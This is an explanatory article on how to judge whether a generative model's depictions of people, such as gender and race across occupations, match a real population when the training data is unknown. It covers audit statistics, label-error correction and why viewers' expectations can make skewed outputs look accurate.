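# Judging whether a generative model's outputs represent a population when its training sample is unknown

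## What does it mean to call a model's outputs unrepresentative?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, pictures, sound or video after learning from a very large number of existing examples. Many of these outputs depict people, such as a nurse at work or a family at dinner. People who see many of these depictions may ask whether they represent the group they show. Outsiders usually cannot inspect the examples a commercial model learned from, so they have to judge from its outputs. "Represent" also has several meanings, which give different answers about the same set of pictures.

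### From examples to an output distribution

To build a generative model, developers collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes, then delete duplicates and harmful material and sometimes adjust the mix of topics and sources. An image model's examples are mostly pictures with captions, and a language model's are stretches of text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs resemble the examples, which produces a base model. Developers then train the base model further on instructions, human ratings or other rewards. This post-training can change what the model tends to produce.

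*A Taxonomy of the Biases of the Images* (2024) treats an image model as a probability distribution that depends on the request. When someone asks for a picture of an engineer, the program samples one image from all those it could produce for that request, so repeating the request produces a different engineer. The output distribution is how often each kind of depiction appears when someone makes the same request many times.

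Now take a country in which 20% of working engineers are women. Three shares matter:

- P is the share in the target population, the people whom the outputs are supposed to represent. Here P is 20%.
- D is the share in the relevant training data, meaning the examples from which the model learned what an engineer looks like.
- Q is the share in the outputs.

Q needs careful interpretation when the outputs are pictures. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, distinguish gender identity, a person's own sense of being a man, a woman or something else, from the gender that others perceive. An engineer in a generated picture has no gender identity, so "10% women" means that viewers, or a classifier, label 10% of the figures as women, whereas labour surveys count actual people.

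A single picture has no meaningful Q. One picture of a male engineer is likely whether the model draws women 20% of the time or never. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) makes the same point about language. The sentence "he was a doctor" does no harm alone, but a model that makes doctors male more often than any other gender may do harm in aggregate. Omissions are even harder to spot in individual outputs. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) gives the example of a program that writes fantasy stories and never makes the villain a woman, which no single story could reveal.

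The collection also has to be large. If a model's Q is 20%, about one in nine sets of ten pictures will show only men. The margin of error around 20% is about eight percentage points either way with 100 pictures, and about 2.5 points with 1,000.

### Three claims that share one word

Suppose that D is 15% and Q is 10%. Someone who calls this model's engineers unrepresentative could mean any of the following:

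1. The outputs differ from the population (10% against 20%).
2. The training data differs from the population (15% against 20%). Where this gap arises from the way examples came to be in the data (who took the photographs, what the developers collected, what their filters removed), it is sampling bias.
3. The model distorts its data (10% against 15%). Where the model exaggerates a trait that is common in a group or sets it apart from other groups, the gap is output stereotyping. Machine-learning researchers call an imbalance that grows between data and outputs bias amplification.

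With these numbers all three claims are true, and the first gap is the sum of the other two. But they can come apart. If D were 10% and the model copied it faithfully, claims 1 and 2 would hold and claim 3 would fail. If D were 10% and post-training pushed Q up to 20%, the outputs would match the workforce although the data was skewed and the model had distorted it. (That distortion would not count as output stereotyping, since it weakens the common pattern.)

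Researchers use "bias" for all three claims. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines the bias of the data as D minus some ideal share, the bias of the outputs as Q minus the same ideal share, and the "bias shift" as the distance between D and Q. If the ideal is the workforce figure of 20%, the data is off by 5 points and the outputs by 10, so the shift is 5. If the ideal is 50%, the data is off by 35 points and the outputs by 40, but the shift is still 5. Because the shift doesn't depend on the ideal, anyone who knows D and Q can settle the third claim without first agreeing on what the model ought to depict. This is little help to someone who has no access to the data.

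The meaning of "amplification" has drifted in the same way. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations with four Stable Diffusion image models released between 2022 and 2024. They subtracted the share of women in US labour statistics from the share in the pictures and called the result an "amplification gap". On average, the share of women in the pictures was 20 to 31 percentage points too low, depending on the model. This is good evidence for the first claim, but no evidence for or against the third, because the calculation doesn't use the training data.

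*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared outputs with training data for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. Its engineer example shows how much the result depends on which training images count as "relevant" in the definition of D. Women appeared in 25% of training images whose captions mentioned an engineer, but in only 10% of generated images of engineers. Many of those captions included a word for gender, while the prompt did not. Among the training images whose captions also left gender out, the share of women was about 10%, the same as in the outputs. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) still gives the drop from 25% to 10% as its example of amplification, without this correction.

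A fourth use is unrelated to sampling or the model. Seshadri and colleagues define bias as a departure from an even split between men and women, so the imaginary country's own workforce would be biased. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, use "historical bias" for cases where the data reflects the world perfectly and the problem is in the world itself. Women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, but measuring P cannot settle whether an image search for "CEO" should show 5% women.

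Even the more exact terms have conflicting meanings. Suresh and Guttag use "representation bias" to mean a shortage of some group in the development data, while Smith and colleagues use it to mean a lopsided output distribution. When the word "bias" appears in an audit, the reader does best to check which quantity was subtracted from which.

### What "representative" can mean

In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) trace the word "representativeness" through more than a century of use and conclude that it "can rarely stand alone". Their history includes at least five meanings, which can be applied to a set of 1,000 pictures of engineers, 100 of them women, where the target is a workforce that is 20% women.

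In everyday use, "representative" means *typical*. Most engineers in the country are men, so a picture of a man is representative in this sense, and so are 1,000 pictures of men. This is the only sense in which a single picture can be unrepresentative, as a picture of an engineer in a ball gown would be. The meaning of "typical" also tends to shift from what is common towards what someone regards as normal. Chasalow and Levy describe *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, for which the researchers wanted a city "as representative as possible" of American life. They chose Muncie partly because its Black and foreign-born population was small, admitted that this made it unusual, and left Black students' answers out of a table of opinions.

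A second meaning is the *miniature*, a small copy with the same proportions as the whole. The Norwegian statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer presented this idea to the International Statistical Institute in 1895. The 1,000 pictures fail this standard because they contain half as many women as they should. A set with exactly 200 women would match the population on gender but might still not match it on age, or on the age of the women. No sample can match its population on every trait and every combination of traits, so calling a model's outputs unrepresentative means little without naming the trait.

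Statisticians later applied the word "representative" to the sampling procedure instead of the sample. For Jerzy Neyman, whose 1934 paper made random sampling the standard, a method of selection is representative if it supports sound estimates whatever the population looks like. Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, stresses that such a procedure doesn't always produce a miniature of the population, since a properly random draw can be lopsided by chance. In the procedural sense, repeated requests for pictures give a good random sample of what the model produces, but they are not a sample of engineers and would not be one even if Q equalled 20%.

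In a looser sense derived from Neyman's idea, a sample only has to allow *accurate inference*. A survey may deliberately include too many people from a small group if the statisticians know by how much and weight the answers accordingly. The 100 women would then not be a problem if someone knew how much less likely a woman was to appear, but a model's outputs come with no such weights.

Machine-learning researchers often use "representative" to mean *coverage*, or having enough examples of every group for a system to work well on all of them. Chasalow and Levy cite a proposal by Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji for "user-representative" datasets, which contain equal numbers from each subgroup. A hundred pictures of women may be enough for coverage, but the equal-numbers rule would require 500. Even a set that matched the workforce's proportions exactly would fail that rule, because it would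 include only 200 women.

In the political sense of the word, a representative stands for others by being like them, and people have a claim to see themselves included. Here too, likeness is not the only basis for choosing representatives. When the *American Agriculturist* magazine recruited volunteers in 1862 to report on harvests, it wanted men of unusually good judgement, who could speak for their neighbours because they were better informed. Someone who asks for half of all generated engineers to be women may be making this kind of political claim about who should appear, which labour statistics do not refute. They may already know that P is 20%.

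### Representative of whom?

Even if we agree that "representative" means a miniature of the population, whether a model's outputs are representative depends on the target population. Suppose that women are 20% of engineers in the country, 28% of engineers worldwide and 10% of the people in photographs of engineers (all three figures are invented). A model with a Q of 10% then shows half the correct share of women for the country, about a third of it for the world, and exactly the correct share for the photographs.

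Real audits often have to choose between reference populations that give very different results. In the pictures that Gupta and Brown generated, between 8% and 20% of cleaners were women, depending on the model. US statistics have no category "cleaner", but they list janitors and building cleaners, about 29% of whom are women, and maids and housekeeping cleaners, about 89% of whom are. The models' share of women is therefore 9 to 21 percentage points too low if the reference is janitors and 69 to 81 points too low if it is maids. Women are underrepresented either way, as Gupta and Brown point out, but the size of the gap depends almost entirely on which occupation "cleaner" is taken to mean. The result for scientists is less clear. The models drew 1% to 18% of them as women, which is far below the 48% for all scientists in the statistics, but the top of that range barely differs from the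 roughly 20% among physicists.

Whether data is representative also depends on place and date. Suresh and Guttag give the example that data representative of Boston may not represent Indianapolis, and data from Boston thirty years ago may not represent Boston today. A request for "a photo of an engineer" names neither a place nor a year. Some requests have no measurable target, because nobody keeps statistics on who counts as "a happy person". In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) conclude that whoever judges the outputs should first declare a target, such as equal shares, national figures or world figures, and then measure how far the outputs are from it. Other people can then dispute the choice of target, which may still be wrong.

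Photographs of workers are a different population from workers, though they are the most tempting substitute. *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025), for instance, takes its "real-world" distribution of computer programmers from 48 pictures on Google Images. Most of the programmers in them wore informal clothes, so it counted a change that made a model's programmers dress more variously as a step away from reality. It may have been one, but the 48 pictures are a sample of what a search engine ranks highly, not of the people who write software.

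The two populations differ measurably. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, had human coders label the faces in the top 100 Google results for thousands of social categories, and matched 685 occupations with US labour figures. On a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), the occupations averaged 0.08 in the official figures and 0.15 in the pictures, or roughly 54% and 57.5% men. The average gap is modest, but a model that reproduced online photographs of workers without error would still show too many men.

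### When the stereotype is already in the data

A skewed training sample and stereotyping by the model can overlap as explanations for unrepresentative outputs, because the sampling process can collect too much stereotyped material. Photographers, picture editors and people who post online choose what to show, and they may prefer an engineer who fits the stereotype.

Age gives a cleaner test of representativeness than most traits because official statistics record it. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Women appeared younger than men across occupations and social roles, although the US census shows no systematic age difference between women and men at work. In production and service industries, women were older than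 men in every census year the researchers checked, but appeared younger in Google's images. Coders misjudging faces can't fully explain the effect, because women were also 6.5 years younger on average on IMDb, where the researchers used celebrities' recorded ages and dated photographs. Some of that gap may come from the entertainment business rather than the choice of photographs. Either way, a collection of images can make women as a group seem younger than they are even when each image is accurate.

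A model that learned from such pictures and copied them exactly would draw women engineers younger than men engineers. Its outputs would be stereotyped in the ordinary sense, Q would equal D, and sampling bias would be the only fault. Another model could learn from pictures with no age gap and add one through the kinds of exaggeration that training and post-training can produce. A third could learn half the gap from its pictures and add the other half. When the same researchers had ChatGPT write résumés, it made women younger and less experienced than men. The online material was already skewed in that direction, so the résumés alone are consistent with all three explanations.

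## Can outputs be compared with a population when the training data is unknown?

Outputs can be compared with a population even when the training data is unknown, as long as the trait is measurable and the auditor names a benchmark, which is an outside measurement of the population such as a census or labour survey. The auditor estimates the trait's distribution in the outputs (Q) by requesting many of them, and takes its distribution in the population (P) from the benchmark. Neither step requires the training data (D), so an outsider can find, within a margin of error, that women's share of the engineers a model draws is half their share of the engineering workforce. This tests whether the outputs are a miniature of the population, and the result doesn't depend on whether viewers find the pictures accurate. Most of the difficulty is in making sure Q and P measure the same thing.

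### Choosing the population and the wording

An audit starts from a trait, a place and a date. US software developers are a convenient real example because their share of women is close to the imaginary engineers' 20%. The Institute for Women's Policy Research, IWPR (2026), puts it at 20.5% for 2025. That figure covers only people who work at least 35 hours a week, and it averages eleven months because a government shutdown stopped data collection in October. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) takes such figures from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, so P has its own margin of error, which is wider for small occupations.

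The prompt should then ask for people from that population. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), an audit of written character profiles, or personas, asked each language model for a profile of someone in a given occupation "in the United States". This makes US labour statistics a fairer benchmark than they would be for the prompt "a photo of an engineer", which names no country.

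The wording of a prompt can change who appears in the outputs, even when the alternatives look interchangeable. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) asked two commercial image models, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, for photorealistic pictures of "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone". Each model produced 400 pictures per wording. With GPT Image 1.5, the share of women was 0.8% for "a human being", 8% for "an individual", 36% for "a person" and 72.5% for "someone". Chance can't explain differences that large in sets of 400. The model's overall figure of 29% women is an average over four phrases that the researcher happened to pick, and without "someone" it would be 15%. Gemini's share of women stayed between 86.5% and 99.5% across the four wordings.

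An auditor can deal with this by fixing several wordings before generating anything and reporting the results for each one separately. Each wording then needs its own large set of outputs. Gupta and Brown used five wordings per occupation and found that the share of men varied more between wordings in the newest Stable Diffusion model they tested (a standard deviation of 13.3 points) than in the oldest (9.6 points). But they had only 20 pictures per wording, and with so few, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 11 points when the true share is near half. Much of the variation they found may therefore be noise.

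Another fair objection is that a neutral prompt doesn't request a demographic average. Someone who types "an engineer" wants one engineer, not a random draw from the profession, and a model that always drew a man would answer each such request acceptably. The audit instead measures the combined results of all such requests. A large gap shows that those pictures, taken together, don't match the population, but it doesn't prove that the model misread the request or would fail to produce a realistic mix if asked. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest comparing prompts for "a typical" engineer with prompts for "a random" one, which would help to distinguish a model that defaults to the most common case from one that can't produce anything else.

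### How many outputs are enough?

Each output should come from a separate conversation. Van der Linden and colleagues did this so that a model could not balance a new profile against earlier ones, and they kept the default settings because most users do. The auditor should also decide in advance how to treat refusals and pictures without a visible face, since dropping them can change Q.

Suppose that 400 pictures of engineers include 40 women, so the observed share is 10%. The standard error of a share q among n independent outputs is √(q(1 − q)/n), which here is √(0.10 × 0.90/400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.9 points, in each direction, so Q probably lies between 7.1% and 12.9%. The workforce figure of 20% is far outside that range. If Q were 20%, sets of 400 pictures would contain 80 women on average, with a standard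 deviation of 8, and fewer than one set in a million would contain 40 or fewer.

If P is exact, the gap is 10 points, give or take 2.9. If the survey behind P has a standard error of 1 point, the combined standard error is √(1.5² + 1²) = 1.8 points, and the margin grows to 3.5 points.

Halving the margin takes four times as many outputs. With 10,000 it is at most one point, and by then chance matters much less than the wording, the labels and the benchmark. Two qualifications apply at any size:

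- An audit that makes many comparisons will find some gaps by luck. With 41 occupations and four models there are 164 comparisons, and about eight of the 95% intervals would miss P even if every model matched the workforce exactly.
- The formula assumes independent outputs. Gupta and Brown give a margin of up to 9.8 points for 100 pictures of an occupation, but they reused the same 20 random starting points for all five wordings. Pictures that grow from the same starting point can resemble one another, so the real margin may be wider.

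### Labelling the outputs

A written persona can state its gender. Pictures need a label, which usually comes from face-analysis software, and the software makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of women it labels as women, and its specificity is the share of men it labels as men. The observed share of women therefore has two parts, the women it recognises and the men it mislabels:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

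Solving this for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews it. If software with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 labels 20% of the engineers in a model's pictures as women, the true share is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10/0.85, or about 12%. Among 1,000 such pictures, about 118 show women, and the software labels 112 of them correctly. The other 882 show men, and it labels 88 of them as women. If the real workforce is 20% women, an auditor who skipped the correction would report a match, although the model's share is about 8 points too low.

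In the earlier example, the observed share was 10%. With the same software, whose specificity is 0.90, the corrected share would be zero, so all 40 "women" could be mislabelled men. An observed share below 10% would give a negative answer. As Edwards and colleagues explain, an impossible answer means that the assumed error rates don't fit the observed share. The same problem could affect Gupta and Brown's engineers, 3% to 4% of whom their software labelled as women. One of the researchers checked 50 pictures from the whole study and agreed with the software on 48, or 96%. If 96% were also the specificity, an observed share of 4% would be corrected to zero, and 3% would be impossible. The check was too small to show whether this is the case, since 48 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from roughly 86% to 99%. It also gives only one overall rate, while the formula needs both sensitivity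 and specificity. Gupta and Brown's conclusion about engineers still holds, because correcting for mislabelled men would only lower the share of women.

Correction also widens the margin of error. For 400 pictures with an observed share of 20%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points before correction and 4.6 after, if the error rates are known exactly. If the auditor estimated those rates from 200 pictures of women and 200 of men, the margin is 6.3 points, and the corrected share lies between 5% and 18%.

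To estimate the error rates, an auditor needs pictures with known labels. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), the researchers obtained these by requesting groups whose members all had the same stated gender and race, such as three Black women. They kept the pictures with the right number of faces and tested three labelling programs on the resulting 1,832 faces. This method assumes that the image model drew what they requested. A face requested by gender and race may also be easier to classify than one generated without those instructions, and Edwards and colleagues stress that error rates are useful only if they also apply to the main study. Error rates may differ between groups within that study, too. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a program that rated the attractiveness of generated faces was wrong for 23%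 of female faces and 9% of male ones.

An auditor with no reliable error rates can still work out how inaccurate the software would have to be to explain the gap. If 20% of the engineers were women and the software labelled only 10% as women, it must have missed at least half of the women. That would be surprising on clear portraits, but less so on small or blurred faces.

Even after correction, Q counts the figures that viewers would call women, whereas labour surveys record what people report about themselves. For gender, perception and self-report agree for most people, so the comparison is reasonable if the auditor states what each side measures. Race is harder to compare. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the apparent race of each generated face,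 and two of the researchers labelled 300 of the pictures themselves. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.786 between the two researchers and averaged 0.715 between them and the model. For the Hispanic category, it was only 0.463. People of Hispanic origin can have any appearance, so there is no agreed true label from which to calculate an error rate, and the correction formula cannot be applied.

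### What audits with a benchmark have found

Van der Linden and colleagues collected more than 1.5 million personas in 41 occupations from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, and compared them with US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2023. Each persona came with a stated gender and ethnicity, so the audit did not have to label faces. Providers have since retired some of these model versions.

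In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral made every worker the same gender, and GPT-4 made 99% of them the same gender. Gemini was more varied, with 89% sharing a gender, but its proportions were sometimes very far from the labour statistics. Women were 85% of its software developers, against 20% in the statistics, and 78% of its engineers, against 15%. All four models made most chefs women, though women are 23% of US chefs. In 27 of the 164 model-occupation pairs, the majority gender was the opposite of the real one, and in 20 of those the model made women the majority.

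When outputs are this uniform, averages across occupations can mislead, and figures for single occupations are a better guide. A model that showed every worker as a woman in half of the occupations and as a man in the other half could match a workforce that is half women while being wrong about every occupation. The paper's summary figures are also hard to reconcile. In a regression on all four models together, women are 6 points below their real share at the median occupation, but in separate regressions they are 7 to 11 points above it for three of the four models.

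The race results are hard to interpret because the benchmark and the language models count Hispanic workers differently. Averaged over occupations and models, the share of White workers was 31 points below the benchmark and the share of Black workers 9 points below, while the Hispanic share was 17 points above and the Asian share 12 points above. According to BLS's *Race and Hispanic or Latino Ethnicity*, most BLS publications count Hispanic people in the White, Black and Asian groups and also show them separately. In 2023, 76% of the labour force was White and 19% was Hispanic, and 89% of Hispanic workers were also White, so about 17% of the labour force was in both groups. The models almost never gave a persona more than one label. A model that matched the labour force exactly but labelled each Hispanic worker only as Hispanic would therefore produce 59% White workers, and the audit would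 report a 17-point shortfall caused only by the labelling.

The overlap differs between occupations, so we can't simply subtract 17 from 31, but roughly half of the White shortfall could be an artefact. Van der Linden and colleagues discuss the overlap in connection with multiracial personas, but their White gap still includes it. The overlap explains little of the other differences. Only about 5% of Hispanic workers are also Black, so it accounts for about one point of the Black shortfall. It explains none of the Hispanic excess, including the most striking case, where 99.9% of Gemini's housekeepers were Hispanic, compared with 52% of maids and housekeeping cleaners in the BLS data.

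Mucher and colleagues also used US census data as a population benchmark, but extended the audit beyond occupations. Their prompts name an occupation, a place or a surname statistically associated with race in the United States, but never mention race itself. The researchers call these "proxies" after the indirect evidence that US courts accept in discrimination cases. With 50 prompts of each kind and 100 pictures per prompt from each of three image models, the audit covered 45,000 pictures.

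The audit measures the gap between a model's pictures and the benchmark as a total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. This equals the fraction of pictures that would have to change category to match the benchmark. The average was 0.31 for both Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Some of this distance is due to chance, because with 100 pictures per prompt, even a model that matched the racial mix of the US labour force perfectly would average about 0.06. The surnames Schmidt, Chen and Kim scored below 0.1 for every model, so these results are close to the best the test can show.

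Scores that depend on the Hispanic category are less reliable because those labels are uncertain. The results for Black faces are more reliable, because when labels disagreed about whether a face was Hispanic, the alternative was usually White (59%) or Asian (33%). Imagen 4 Fast produced only 172 faces labelled Black in 15,000 pictures, and it fell short of the census figure for every prompt where that figure was above 5%. The ranking of the models depends on which country's population is used for comparison. Stable Diffusion produced many more Asian faces than the US figures would predict, but Mucher and colleagues note that this is closer to the world's population. A comparison with the global population could therefore rank the three models differently.

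### When there is no benchmark

Balestri's audit of Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 has no population benchmark. It treats an even split between men and women as neutral, and finds 94% women for Gemini and 29% for GPT. For gender, an even split also roughly matches the population, since women are about half of nearly every country.

Race is harder to compare because "a person" does not specify a country, and racial mix varies widely between countries. Software labelled about 96% of each model's faces as white. This is far above the 59% of the US labour force that is White and not Hispanic, and even further above any plausible world figure, but it might be about right for a country where nearly everyone is white. None of the 1,600 Gemini faces was labelled "Black", which suggests that the true rate of that label is below about 0.2%.

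Balestri also measured skin colour directly. About 90% of GPT's faces fell into the two lightest of six skin types. Gemini's faces were more varied, and for "a person" most of them were in the third type or darker, although the software called nearly all of them white. Make-up may explain some of the difference, since women in the pictures often wore blush or warm tones, which register as darker skin in the colour measurement.

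### Is the population the right standard?

None of these audits defines fairness as matching the population. Mucher and colleagues point out that 5% of US lawyers are Black and ask whether a model should reproduce that figure or show a more equal profession. One school might reasonably want pictures that resemble its own district, while another might want pupils to see lawyers who look like them. Similarly, Van der Linden and colleagues note that some people would welcome the high share of women in senior professions among the personas, while others would call it inaccurate.

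The measurement is useful to both sides of that argument. Someone who wants half of all generated engineers to be women needs to know that the current figure is 10%, and so does someone who wants 20%. Mucher and colleagues also give a legal reason for separating the two questions. They argue that a US public body that required companies to meet racial targets could face a constitutional challenge, while an audit that only reports how outputs differ from census figures probably would not.

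### Why the gap exists

This kind of audit can show that Q and P differ without showing why. Balestri suggests that Google may have tuned Gemini to counteract a male bias in its training data and overcorrected, while GPT Image 1.5 may have stayed closer to unfiltered material from the internet. Both guesses are plausible, but the 3,200 pictures do not test them.

Van der Linden and colleagues see the similar results from four companies' models as a sign of shared training data. They acknowledge that the models may instead have responded alike to the study's single prompt. Similar post-training could also explain the results. Their term "stereotype exaggeration" also needs care. It means that occupations are more segregated in a model's outputs than in reality, which compares Q with P, whereas output stereotyping as used here compares Q with D.

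Women are 20% of real software developers but 85% of the software developer personas Gemini generated, a gap of 65 points. The audit would find the same gap whatever the share of women among developers in the relevant training data, so it can't show where the gap came from. If that share was 20%, training or later tuning added all 65 points. If it was 50%, the training sample accounts for 30 points and the model for 35. If it was 85%, the model reproduced the whole gap from a skewed sample.

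## Why can a depiction look accurate to observers when it is not?

Most people who see generated pictures of engineers have no labour survey data to check them against, so they compare the pictures with the engineers they expect to see. That expectation comes from their own sample of engineers, drawn from colleagues, relatives, news photographs, films and search results. The pictures look accurate when they match this expectation, even if they do not match the population.

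Call the share that an observer expects E. The gap the observer notices is Q − E, which has two parts:

Q − E = (Q − P) − (E − P)

The first bracket is the model's error and the second is the observer's. Suppose again that 20% of engineers are women, but only 10% of the engineers a model draws are. An observer who expects 10% makes the same error as the model, so the errors cancel and the pictures look right. An observer who expects 20% notices the full 10-point gap. If the developers corrected the model to draw 20% women, the first observer would see twice as many women as expected and might well complain of bias.

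A depiction can look accurate when the model and the observer share the same error. This can happen by luck, but it is more likely when both errors have the same cause. If women are 10% of the people in photographs of engineers, a model trained on those photographs could depict 10% of engineers as women, and a viewer who grew up with them could expect the same share. Their agreement is weak evidence about engineers, though it is good evidence about the photographs. Asking a hundred more viewers wouldn't help much, because averaging their answers reduces individual errors but not the errors they all took from the same media.

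### Where expectations come from

According to one theory, the social sampling model, people guess how common a trait is in a population by thinking of the people they know, and rely on them less if they seem unlike that population. For distant populations, they need other sources, such as the news.

Eminente, Olsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interplay between social contact and media exposure*, applied this theory to a survey of 866 people in the United States. Respondents estimated the share of people of color in their neighbourhood, city, state and country, and described their own social circle and news habits. An estimate counted as too high if it exceeded the census figure by more than a tenth of that figure, for example above 44% where the census figure was 40%. White respondents who had people of color in their social circle overestimated the share in their neighbourhood and city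 more often than those who did not. For the whole country, this difference nearly vanished, and overestimation was instead associated with how often respondents noticed news about people of color.

This pattern roughly matches the theory, but the evidence for it is weaker than the statistics suggest. The researchers drew 1,000 random resamples of each group's answers and tested them against one another as if each resample were a separate observation. With enough resamples, almost any difference would appear statistically significant. The data are also correlational, and people who already overestimate a group may simply notice more news about it.

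In an experiment reported in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) varied the share of women in image search results for an occupation. Participants' estimates of the real share of women moved in the same direction, though only modestly. Participants also gave higher ratings to results that fitted the occupation's stereotype. So the pictures people find online can shift the standard by which they judge later pictures, and a generative model may well have learned from the same ones.

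### Errors about the size of groups

People's stated estimates of group sizes are often far from the truth. In two 2022 YouGov polls that covered 43 groups, Americans estimated on average that 30% of adults were gay or lesbian, when the true figure was 3%, and that 21% were transgender, when it was 0.6%.

People tend to overestimate the size of small groups. Much of this error probably comes from uncertainty about proportions rather than from media that show too many members of these groups. In *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate*, Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) analysed 100,170 estimates from 22 countries and concluded that people who are unsure of a proportion shift their answer towards a middling value. This raises estimates of small groups and lowers estimates of large ones. The same thing happens when people estimate how many Americans own a washing machine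 or hold a valid passport, where prejudice and media coverage are unlikely to matter.

In a simplified example, a person estimates a group's size by averaging a correct impression with a general guess of 40%. They would put a group of 3% at 21.5% and a group of 90% at 65%. The error arises when they turn the impression into a number, which makes it difficult to measure E by asking people for percentages. A viewer who answers that 30% of engineers are women, when the truth is 20%, may still find a set of pictures with 20% women normal.

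Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, accept that people's estimates are pulled towards the middle but think that perception is distorted too. They draw on *Minority salience and the overestimation of individuals from minority groups* (2022), an earlier paper they wrote with three colleagues, which reports 12 experiments with 942 participants. In two of the experiments, 45% of the faces shown were Black, and participants' average estimate was above 50%. A pull towards the middle can't easily explain an estimate above 50% if people expect a minority to be less than half. Kardosh and Sklar argue that uncommon people stand out, so viewers notice and remember more of them.

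Researchers disagree about whether this overestimation has anything to do with ethnicity. In *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) point out that people also overestimate how common blue marbles are when most of the marbles are red. They also dispute the single experiment behind the claim that social knowledge adds to the effect. Kardosh and Sklar cite a preregistered replication of that experiment, in which participants gave higher estimates for Black faces than for White faces when each made up a quarter of the display.

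A depiction can look accurate because observers misjudge the proportions in it. Someone who scans a page of 100 generated engineers, 10 of them women, may think there were more than 10. If women make up 20% of the actual workforce, the page would then seem closer to that share than it is, even to a viewer who correctly expects 20%.

Other errors seem to follow stereotypes. In *The Parties in Our Heads*, Ahler and Sood (2018) reported that Americans thought 32% of Democrats were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, when the actual figure was about 6%, and that 38% of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when about 2% did. Both groups are small, so the pull of estimates towards the middle must explain some of this. Ahler and Sood concluded from their experiments that people's ideas about the parties also contribute. It is uncertain how much, because Guay and colleagues found that the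 pull towards the middle generally explains such errors much better than explanations specific to one group.

Vinluan and Kraus (2026), in *The misperception of Asian subgroup representation in STEM*, asked participants to imagine 100 Asian Americans with advanced degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and to divide them among subgroups. In the census data, 50 of the 100 would be Indian American and 32 Chinese American, with only 2 or 3 each for Japanese, Korean, Filipino and Vietnamese Americans. Participants thought of East Asians as more typical Asian Americans and tended to see them as overrepresented in these fields, while they saw Southeast Asians as underrepresented. In one of the studies, 197 people who held such degrees themselves also misjudged the shares, which suggests that working in a field doesn't guarantee a good idea of who else is in it.

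A model that usually drew Asian American scientists as Japanese or Korean might therefore look right to many viewers, including some scientists.

### Places as outsiders imagine them

The studies of group size concern people's expectations and don't use generated pictures. In *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether people who live in a region and people who don't accept the same pictures of it, using over 65,000 annotations from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia.

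The pictures showed bags, cars, cooking pots, dogs, plates of food and storefronts. Some were real photographs from GeoDE, a collection of everyday scenes from several regions. The rest came from two image models of the time, labelled "DM w/ CLIP" and "LDM 2.1" in the paper. Prompts named either the object alone or the object and a region, as in "car in Africa".

In the most relevant task, an annotator looked at one picture and ticked every region where an object like the one shown might be found, then did the same for the background. One annotator in each of the three regions judged each of the 6,600 pictures.

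Each real photograph was taken in a known region, so judgments about where it belongs can be checked. Annotators who lived in that region recognised the object and the background as belonging there more often than outsiders did. Some of the disagreement was over plain objects. Residents tended to accept a bag with no regional pattern more readily than outsiders did, presumably because they knew that people around them carry ordinary bags.

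The results for generated pictures were more mixed, and outsiders were sometimes more accepting than residents. Outsiders often approved of stereotypical objects that residents rejected, such as very simple cooking pots for Southeast Asia. They also more readily accepted rural scenes and rudimentary infrastructure as typical of Africa and Southeast Asia, and they were more likely than Europeans to think that pasta in sauce or meat with potatoes represented European food. The real photographs rarely showed the exaggerated backgrounds that the models produced.

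After the task, 23 annotators explained how they had decided. One in Southeast Asia had looked for European places that were "classy or elegant", and one in Europe wrote that African houses "were not developed". Another had sometimes searched Google for pictures to compare. That annotator's expectation came directly from the web, where image models also get most of their examples.

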